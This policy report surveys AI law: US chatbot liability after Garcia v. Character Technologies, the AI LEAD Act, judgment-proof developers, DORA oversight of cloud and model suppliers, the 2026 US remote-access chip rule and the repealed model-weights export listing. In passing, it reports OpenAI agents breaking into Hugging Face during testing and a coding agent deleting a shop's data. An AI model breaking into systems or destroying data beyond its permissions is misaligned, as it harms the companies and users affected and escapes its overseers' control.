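The United States has no federal product liability statute for software. Claims depend mostly on state law, and American courts have often treated software as a service or as expression rather than a product. The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, issued by a federal trial court in Florida in May 2025.

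Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app in which users talk with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of intense use. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was speech. She also let claims proceed against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying a component.

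At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. No jury considered either question. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, along with several other families, and did not disclose the terms. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

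An American in the Hamburg designer's position would get little help from *Garcia*. In most states, product liability covers injury and damage to property other than the product, but not purely financial loss, and courts disagree about whether deleted data is property. She would probably have to rely on her contract, but American commercial law generally lets a seller conspicuously disclaim implied warranties and exclude consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable. She might recover her subscription fees but get nothing for her photographs, which German law protects despite the contract.

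The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would change this by classing AI systems as products in federal law. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about the product. A business that deploys someone else's system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so it could cover the shop's lost sales, which the EU Directive does not. It would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit liability, and require foreign developers to name a US agent whom claimants can serve with a lawsuit. It would not require approval before release.

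### The case for treating AI as normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for this general approach in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. Companies have to reorganise work before a new capability has much effect, and they move slowly where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, legislators have time to watch what goes wrong and respond, as they did with cars.

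Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety is mostly not a property of a model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is running a marketing campaign or trying to steal passwords, so they would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters. The Hamburg company, for example, could have prevented its loss without changing the model, by requiring confirmation before its coding agent deleted anything. Product law suits this kind of problem because it judges the whole product in the setting where people use it.

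They are also wary of stricter classifications because limiting powerful models to a few trusted companies is hard to enforce and concentrates power in those companies. They would rather make society resilient to misuse, and they support measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Their argument therefore supports measures beyond liability, but it counts against licensing models before release.

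The argument is weakest in assuming that harm will mostly follow deployment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before commercial release. The Product Liability Directive largely leaves that question open. Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service, and a company such as Hugging Face could not claim anyway.

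The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded a replacement. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted the replacement to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

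### Harms larger than the company

Liability encourages care only as far as the defendant can pay. Suppose that an AI company with assets of $20 billion faces a 2% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and that it could halve the chance by spending $1 billion. The precaution would save society an expected $5 billion (1% of $500 billion). It would save the company an expected $200 million, because the company can't lose more than its $20 billion. A company that looked only at its own finances would not spend the money. Economists call a defendant that can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. The problem is worst for the catastrophes that people fear most from frontier models.

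Claimants may recover little when an AI company goes bankrupt, as Character.AI shows on a small scale. Investors once valued the company at more than $1 billion. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December it announced a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against a company, and people with injury claims are usually paid after lenders who hold collateral.

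The lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company listed its high costs first, and then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". No court found that the company owed more than its assets were worth. Claimants may also be able to pursue a richer defendant, as Garcia did with Google. A multinational that owns its AI laboratory can pay far more than a start-up, but even a multinational could not pay $500 billion.

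Legislators could require insurance, as they do for cars and nuclear plants. An insurer has reason to inspect a company's safety practices and charge more if they are poor. But insurance raises the amount at stake only up to the policy's limit. In the example above, with $10 billion of cover, the precaution would save the company and its insurer $300 million together, well short of its cost. It would pay for itself only if they had at least $100 billion at stake. Insurers may not want to cover even the smaller risks, and in 2026 some American liability policies began to exclude claims involving generative AI. The EU Directive does not require insurance, but the Commission must report on its availability by December 2030, and member states may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

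Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a different remedy in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a modest accident shows that a company had risked a much larger one. If an accident that cost $50 million had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 billion of damage, the court would add the expected cost of that larger risk, $500 million, to the award. The company would pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still had the money, which would give it a reason to prevent one.

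The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first, and on courts being able to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. The punitive award in the example is also ten times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would be constitutional, so Congress or the courts might have to allow larger ones. The EU Directive provides only for compensation.

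## Cloud providers as critical suppliers

The Hamburg shop in the previous section could not claim compensation for the four days when it took no orders. Lawmakers who treat a service as infrastructure worry mainly about such interruptions, because thousands of customers may depend on one service and lose it at the same time. Even a model without defects can become unavailable if its servers fail, its developer goes bankrupt, or a government orders it switched off.

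Finance has the most detailed rules on the risks from outside suppliers. Such suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered by EU regulators' first annual report on these failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

### What DORA requires of a bank

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It regulates their use of information and communication technology (ICT) services, which it defines as digital and data services that users receive through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. This definition easily covers hosted access to a model.

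The bank has most of the duties and remains fully responsible for its legal obligations even when a supplier does the work. It must keep a register of all its ICT contracts and mark those that support a "critical or important function", meaning one whose disruption would materially harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. It must also tell its supervisor about any planned contract for such a function.

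Before signing a contract, a bank must assess whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already relies on the same company elsewhere. It must also look at the supplier's own suppliers. Banks often use a model through another company's software, and Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes that they must then consider their dependence on the model's developer.

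Every contract must state where the supplier will process data and how the bank will recover its data if the supplier fails. For critical functions, the contract must also set precise performance targets and give the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights of inspection and audit. The supplier must agree to keep providing the service during a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. A small bank may struggle to get these terms from a large AI developer, but without them it can't lawfully use the model for a critical function.

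The bank also needs an exit plan for each of these functions. It must identify alternatives, work out how to move the service to another supplier or bring it in-house, and test the plan periodically.

### How a supplier becomes critical

One bank's register doesn't reveal that 300 other banks use the same supplier. DORA therefore gives the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities, the job of finding suppliers that are critical to the whole sector. They have to consider all of the following:

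- how badly a large-scale failure would affect financial services, given the number of customers and their assets
- how important those customers are to the financial system
- how far they rely on the supplier for critical functions, directly or through subcontractors
- how hard the supplier would be to replace

The authorities began with the banks' registers, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), an announcement by the securities authority ESMA. They then assessed the candidates with national supervisors and gave each a chance to object. In November 2025 they named 19 companies. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange.

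No specialist AI developer is on the list, but Google Cloud is, and Google develops frontier models. The authorities must assess a supplier on the services of its whole corporate group. A bank therefore has a supplier under direct oversight if it uses Google's models through Google Cloud, but not if it buys access from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, Business Quarter reports. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but the officials named no company and gave no timetable.

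A supplier can apply for designation itself and must get an answer within six months. It might apply because an official examination could give a bank's auditors some reassurance. Once designated, it would pay fees that cover the cost of its oversight. A company from outside the EU would also have to set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms could no longer use it.

### The overseer's powers

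Each critical supplier has a Lead Overseer, the one of the three authorities that supervises the largest share of the supplier's customers by assets. The overseer examines the supplier's security, reliability, risk management and testing, and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. It can demand documents, summon company representatives for explanations and enter premises. Afterwards it issues recommendations, for example on security updates or a risky subcontractor.

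A supplier that obstructs this work faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. This is roughly 0.5% of annual turnover, compared with a maximum of 2.5% under the Cyber Resilience Act.

The penalty applies only if the supplier withholds information, resists an investigation or fails to report on what it has done, not if it rejects a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain its refusal, and the overseer can publicly name it if the explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That would cause the kind of interruption DORA is meant to prevent, so supervisors have to consider the effect on the banks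 and give them time to move.

The overseer has even less power outside the EU, where it can inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities don't object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Control would be weaker over an AI developer that keeps its engineers and most of its servers in the United States.

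### Britain, NIS2 and the Data Act

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", whose detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The law isn't limited to particular technologies, so a company that offers hosted access to a model could qualify. British regulators can give a designated supplier binding directions, whereas the EU's overseer can only make recommendations. In January 2026 a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers. Business Quarter reports that British and EU authorities agreed that same month to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers.

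NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive from 2022, applies to medium-sized and large companies in certain sectors, including cloud computing, without authorities having to designate them. It defines a cloud service as one that lets customers administer a scalable pool of shared computing resources on demand and gives them broad remote access to it. The recitals include software among those resources. A developer that signs up for a model's API and buys more capacity as needed is probably using a cloud service. The case is weaker for a chatbot user, who doesn't administer any computing resources.

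A cloud provider covered by NIS2 must manage its security risks, plan for continuity and report significant incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. For a cloud service, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes counts as significant. These duties partly fill the gap that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves for purely hosted models. DORA replaces the corresponding NIS2 duties for banks but not for their cloud suppliers, so a large supplier can have supervisors under both laws.

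The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. A provider can require no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the move within another 30 days. From January 2027, it can't charge for switching. The Act's definition of a "data processing service" resembles the NIS2 definition of a "cloud computing service" and probably covers model APIs too.

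An AI customer can take less to a new provider than a customer who rents storage. A bank, for example, can export its prompts, its records and the model's answers. It can't take the model's weights, which are the provider's trade secret, and it probably can't take a version that the provider has fine-tuned (trained further) on the bank's data. Only providers of basic computing infrastructure must help a customer get comparable results from the new service.

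| Law | What brings a provider under it | Does hosted access to a model fit? | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA oversight | Designation by the EU authorities | Yes, but they have named no specialist AI developer | Inspections and recommendations |
| UK critical third parties regime | Designation by the Treasury | Yes | Binding directions |
| NIS2 | Size and type of service | Probably for an API, less clearly for a chatbot | Security duties, orders and fines |
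| Data Act | Supplying a data processing service | Probably for an API | The customer's right to switch |

### Eighteen days without a model

Suppose a bank in Lisbon uses an American developer's hosted model to check for fraud. A simple filter flags 20,000 payments a day, and the model decides within seconds which to release. One Friday the model becomes unavailable for 18 days. That is the time between the US order on Fable 5 in June 2026 and the order's withdrawal, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

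The bank's 50 fraud analysts can each review 80 payments a day, or 4,000 in total. That leaves 16,000 unreviewed. If 1% of those are fraudulent and the average fraud is €400, releasing them all would cost €64,000 a day and about €1.15 million over the 18 days. Blocking them all would stop the fraud, but also 15,840 honest payments a day.

Fraud checks on this scale are almost certainly a critical function, so DORA would have required the bank to record the contract in its register, assess how hard the model was to replace, and write a plan for losing it. The bank's supervisor would also have known about the contract. In October 2026, the EU's banking regulator issued further guidelines for large banks on suppliers that suffer an outage or can't continue (Hodge, 2026, *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*).

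A good plan would include a second model that the bank had already tested. Models differ in which payments they flag as suspicious, so the bank would have to set new thresholds before relying on the substitute. It could do this by running the second model on a small sample of live payments every week. The bank might then lose a few hours of automated checks instead of 18 days.

The right substitute depends on which disruption the bank wants to guard against. A hosted model from another American developer would protect it against one company's outage, but not against a US order that covered several developers. An open-weight model on the bank's own servers would protect it against both, though it might catch less fraud.

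None of these laws could have kept the original model running. The contract might promise a transition period, but the developer would have to obey its own government first. An EU subsidiary would not help if the order bound the parent company and the parent controlled the weights. Using the right to switch would take too long, since notice and transfer can take three months and the model would be back in less than three weeks. Customers can do little except prepare, and HSF Kramer advises companies to review their supplier contracts and contingency plans for a sudden loss of access.

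Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues more broadly that allied governments that build their operations on American frontier AI leave themselves at the mercy of the US government. DORA only partly addresses this kind of dependence. A bank must consider the legal risks of using a supplier from outside the EU, but the test for a critical supplier depends on whether alternatives exist, and three American developers would count as three alternatives even though they are all subject to the same government.

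Many banks' exit plans can also fail at once. If 300 banks have chosen the same substitute, its provider may not have enough chips to serve them all on the first day. No single bank can detect this risk, but the authorities can look for it because they collect information from all the registers.

### Dangerous models and downloaded weights

DORA lets a bank use any model from any country if the bank manages the risk. Rules requiring cloud companies to check who rents their chips come from export control.

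The overseer can ask whether a model is available, whether its provider protects customers' data, and whether an update has made the fraud checks worse. DORA does not require it to find out whether the same model could help someone design a biological weapon. Training compute also plays no part in deciding which suppliers are critical. A mediocre model could make its developer a critical supplier if half of Europe's banks used it, while a far more dangerous model offered to only a few dozen organisations would not.

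European financial supervisors worry about the capabilities of frontier models mainly as an external threat. Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports that the three authorities called in August for stronger governance and resilience against cyber risks from advanced models. Banks can improve their defences in response, but DORA gives the authorities no power to keep such a model off the market.

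This oversight mostly does not cover downloaded weights. If the Lisbon bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer isn't an ICT supplier for that purpose, because it provides no ongoing service. The bank must still manage the model as part of its own systems. If the bank rents the servers, the cloud company is its supplier, but that company may know nothing about how the model was trained.

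Keeping a local copy of a model helps a bank maintain continuity because nobody can switch that copy off. An export-control officer would object to the copy for the same reason. A European supervisor could therefore reasonably encourage banks to keep local copies of capable models while American officials tried to stop such copies from leaving the country.

### Should access to models be a utility?

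DORA protects customers only in the financial sector, mostly by requiring them to prepare for a loss of service. Some scholars would put more of the burden on the provider. A common carrier, such as a railway or a telephone company, must serve all customers on reasonable terms without unfair discrimination. Utility regulators may also control prices and forbid companies from ending a service without permission. American telephone carriers, for example, need approval from the Federal Communications Commission before discontinuing a service.

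In a 2024 article on antimonopoly policy, the American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue in detail for applying this tradition to AI. They argue that a few companies dominate important parts of the industry, from chips and cloud computing to models. Their proposed remedies include duties not to discriminate between customers, limits on owning businesses at several levels of the industry, and publicly run alternatives. Nondiscrimination duties could protect a hospital or a small software company, which has no financial supervisor to examine its suppliers. They would also make it harder for a developer to cut off a customer that had become a competitor.

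Models are probably not enough like telephone lines for this to work. Christopher Yoo, another American law professor, argued in a 2018 essay on internet regulation that common carriage works best with uniform products, simple interfaces, stable technology, a finished network, and steady demand and market shares. Frontier models have a fairly simple interface, since customers mostly send text and get text back, but they meet few of his other conditions. Developers replace their models every few months, and a rule against ending a service could force them to keep old ones running on scarce chips. Regulating prices would also be difficult while the product keeps changing.

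A duty to serve everyone would also create safety risks. A provider that had to justify each refusal might cut off a suspicious customer too late. Legislators could allow refusals for suspected misuse, but they would have to define misuse, which the Wassenaar members found difficult for hacking tools. In the United States, developers might also argue that a duty to answer all lawful requests compels them to speak, a question that *Garcia* left open.

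Utility status would restrain companies more than it would restrain governments. It could stop a developer from dropping the Lisbon bank as a customer for commercial reasons, but the developer would still have to comply if its own government ordered it to suspend the service.

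## Renting computing power abroad: the US remote-access rule

Cloud laws mostly let a data centre serve customers from any country. This became a problem for US officials once they began restricting sales of advanced chips, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. Its engineers could stay in Beijing, send their data and training code over the internet, and download the finished weights. In November 2026 BIS brought much of this trade under export control without declaring that renting out a computer is an export.

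### Why renting did not count as exporting

In a January 2009 advisory opinion, a letter explaining how its rules apply to particular facts, BIS concluded that computing capacity supplied over a network is a service. The EAR control goods, software and technology, so a cloud company needed no licence for the computing itself, although sending controlled software for a customer to install still counted as an export. In 2011 BIS added that a cloud company doesn't make a deemed export merely because a foreign employee who maintains its servers might see a customer's controlled data.

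BIS confirmed this approach in a third opinion in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS saw no export when foreigners used software on an American server, as long as they could not download it or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

These opinions became much more important after October 2022, when BIS began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to China. Until then, almost anyone could buy the servers they wanted. In November 2023 BIS extended the requirement to buyers anywhere in the world whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or an arms-embargoed country (Country Group D:5 in the EAR), according to its guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North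 Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore then needed a licence to buy even one advanced chip, but it could still rent thousands of them without permission.

Chinese companies noticed the gap early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. By 2026 renting had become a large business. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. Such data centres could legally supply computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting the chips themselves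 to China, which export law already prohibited.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In a 2023 paper, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies should check their largest customers as banks do under "know your customer" rules, which require a bank to find out who is behind an account and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim wanted the government to set a threshold of computing power, and adjust it over time, so that the checks would apply mainly to customers able to train frontier models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The checks could also warn officials of sudden advances in AI capabilities. Egan and Heim thought this would be more precise than limiting chip sales, because a provider can restrict how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

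In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American companies that rent out servers, and their foreign resellers, to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report any foreign customer whose order could train a large model useful for malicious cyber activity. The rule would not have required licences.

Commerce had not adopted the proposal when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reports on AI training. The part on verifying customers was based on a 2021 order, so the revocation didn't end it, but the administration took a different approach in November 2026.

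Some chip licences do require customer checks. Under the January 2026 licensing policy for China, the company receiving the chips must screen its customers rigorously to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). This condition applies only to companies that receive chips under that policy.

On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself.

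The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026). In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) still described the bill only as having passed the House. Wise expects cloud companies to have to do more customer verification and record-keeping under the bill. Cremean warns that it could also hold back AI development in the United States.

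### What the new rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) was published and took effect on 19 November 2026. It adds section 744.24 to the EAR. Under this section, a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to a customer covered by the rule. The rule covers companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country, and it applies to data centres in any foreign country.

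BIS regulates the end use of the chips and does not define the rental itself as an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old position but doesn't fully overturn it. The 2025 end-use control on chips for training models requires a military purpose, while the new control applies based solely on the location of the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing power.

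A hypothetical operator in Johor, Malaysia, bought 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025, when it needed no licence. It rents 600 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese software company. In March 2027 the subsidiary asks for 200 more to train a language model, which would take it over the limit for "significant" computing power. The operator would need a licence before agreeing, even though no chip would move, because the EAR treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an owner who took no part in the original export, so the operator would need a licence even if it had bought the chips second-hand.

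Buying foreign-made servers would not help either. The EAR usually don't apply to foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies can't use that exception here. An American chip therefore remains controlled after a manufacturer in Taiwan builds it into a server.

The technique also limits what BIS can control. A chip in Virginia has not left the United States, so renting it to the same Chinese company doesn't trigger section 744.24. An American cloud company could therefore need a licence to serve a customer from Johor but not from Virginia, unless another restriction applied. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the Act aims to bring some foreign use of US-hosted computing power under export control.

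BIS will review licence applications case by case. It has exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters for online shops and social media companies, which run these systems on the same kinds of chips that train language models.

### How much computing power is "significant"

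The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS defined in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For a single chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical top speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. The formula counts each operation twice because it combines a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip uses. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length largely offsets this advantage. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

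An H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,824. It therefore takes 759 H100s to exceed the limit of 12,000,000. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed it. In the Johor example, the subsidiary's first 600 H100s total about 9.5 million, and the extra 200 would raise that to about 12.7 million.

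TPP measures speed, while the training-compute thresholds in other AI laws count the total number of operations. A customer below the TPP limit can therefore perform a large calculation by taking longer. At 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need more than ten years to train a dense model with 10^26 operations, but only a little over six months to train a mixture-of-experts model that needs 5 × 10^24.

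The limit therefore makes it impractical to train the largest models on rented chips without a licence, but companies can still train smaller ones. A company could also use 758 chips to adapt an open-weight model and run it for many customers. Faster chips won't weaken the limit, because each one uses up more of the allowance, but better algorithms will let companies do more within it.

An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between its own connected sites. BIS counts the chips in "linked data centers" together, and Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Johor operator supplied the extra 200 chips from a linked site in Indonesia, the total would still be 800.

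A customer might instead rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated operators, none of which would exceed the limit alone. Training one model across three sites is difficult, and connecting the sites to do so might make them "linked". But each site can run its own copy of a finished model without being connected to the others. If BIS discovered that a customer had split the rental deliberately, it could still treat this as evasion.

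### Existing customers and the five countries

Data centres that provided this much computing power to these companies before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which could prevent them from buying more chips.

BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comments, relying on the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, as Johnson notes. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. That leaves it only four weeks to change the limit in response before the licensing deadline, so an operator would be unwise to wait for a change before applying.

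A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries have a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that a buyer might secretly pass the chips on. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

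Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from this country requirement. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the exemption is conditional on monthly reports. If the Johor operator wanted 100 more H100s to serve Malaysian hospitals, its supplier would now need a licence, but an American company building a data centre next door could receive the same chips without one. The exemption does not cover section 744.24, so the American company would still need a licence to rent 800 H100s to the Chinese subsidiary.

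The rule also covers companies that design their own chips and pay a factory, or foundry, to make them. A foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to rebut that presumption for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. Without this change, a company unable to buy or rent Nvidia chips might have found it easier to order its own chips. The rule also formally repealed the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including its listing of model weights.

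### The government's case

BIS describes the control on data centres as a logical extension of the existing rules. A Chinese company already needed a licence to buy advanced chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia, and it can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. BIS fears that such models could help China and other countries develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes that China had exploited for years.

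Renting out computing power gives the United States and its partners one advantage over selling chips, which can't be taken back once sold. As Egan and Heim argued, a provider can cut off a customer. They would lose that leverage if Chinese companies instead built data centres at home with Chinese chips. The leverage is already limited, because a customer who has finished training can download the model's weights and no longer needs the provider.

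The US government has been less consistent about direct sales. In January 2026 it began considering licences to sell China some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. A Chinese company might therefore obtain a licence to buy chips that it would also need permission to rent in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that this policy gives China more high-end chips and improves its ability to develop frontier models.

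The rule does little to make models safer. A Japanese company could rent 100,000 chips in Osaka to train a dangerous model, and section 744.24 would not require anyone to test the model or tell BIS about it. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the provider would have had to check on such a large customer.

### Objections and enforcement

Operators in South-East Asia object mainly to unequal treatment. Garekar describes a two-tier system in Singapore, where local and other non-American operators face strict licensing while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. She also writes that the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. Singapore's government has said it is studying the rule and discussing with US officials how to give the country's companies "trusted access" to chips. BIS maintains that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate business, but a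 Malaysian company that has to wait for a licence may look at Chinese chips instead.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries. It also questions how much new licences will help if the real problem is weak enforcement of the old ones. In the Megaspeed case, if the company smuggled chips into China, it broke existing rules, and another licence requirement might not have stopped it. If it only rented them out, the new control addresses what it did.

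In the rule, BIS also comments on the legality of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these statements significant but contestable. Many operators relied on BIS's 2009 position and will want to know whether they could face penalties for deals made before November 2026. Morrison Foerster also expects the limit and the method of adding sites together to be important subjects for public comments.

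Enforcement depends heavily on data centre operators, who must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, since a company registered in Singapore may have a parent in Shanghai. Choosing not to ask is no defence. However, a customer can hide its ownership behind several shell companies, and a small operator has few ways to find the real owner.

The exemption for recommender systems is even harder to police. A customer could rent 2,000 chips to recommend videos and use half of them to train a language model. The operator would have to monitor its customers' work to detect this, and many customers would refuse to be monitored because their data and code are confidential.

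BIS also needs help from foreign governments, because the data centres and their records are abroad. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with consequences including import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Cooperation is already difficult. According to Garekar, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI gave Singapore's chip investigations little help despite repeated requests.

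Officials in Washington disagree too. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote its text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. ABC News reports that in the week before the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. BIS must now decide licence applications under the rule and answer operators' questions about it.

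## Model weights as a dual-use item: the US listing and its repeal

The remote-access rule controls the chips that train a model, but the finished model's weights are a file that a company can copy and take anywhere. US regulations also listed model weights for 22 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the entry, ECCN 4E091, in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS never enforced the entry and deleted it on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access. The entry remains the most detailed attempt to write a dual-use control for a general-purpose model.

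### What the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless one of two exclusions applied. The count included fine-tuning as well as the original training, but not collecting and sorting data. BIS's technical note illustrates the count using six operations per parameter, the same factor as in the training compute formula given earlier.

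BIS anticipated that a developer might stay under the limit by training on text generated by a stronger model. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and a fifth of that training uses unpublished text from an older closed model that took 7 × 10^25 operations to train. Because the share is above ten percent, the company would have had to add the older model's training operations to its own. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, plus the operations used to generate the text, so the entry would have covered the new model. If the older model had been open-weight, the company would have added only the operations used to generate the text.

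BIS gave reasons for controlling the weights rather than another part of the model. The architecture and code are often public or easy to reconstruct, but they produce meaningless output without the weights. Someone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. A single leak is enough to spread the weights, since anyone with the file can copy it and send it on. BIS wrote that a terrorist group that obtained them could gain permanent access to everything the model can do.

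BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because it thought controls on models below that level would be ineffective. Those models were already on servers around the world and available from foreign developers. It called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

### Trusted countries and companies

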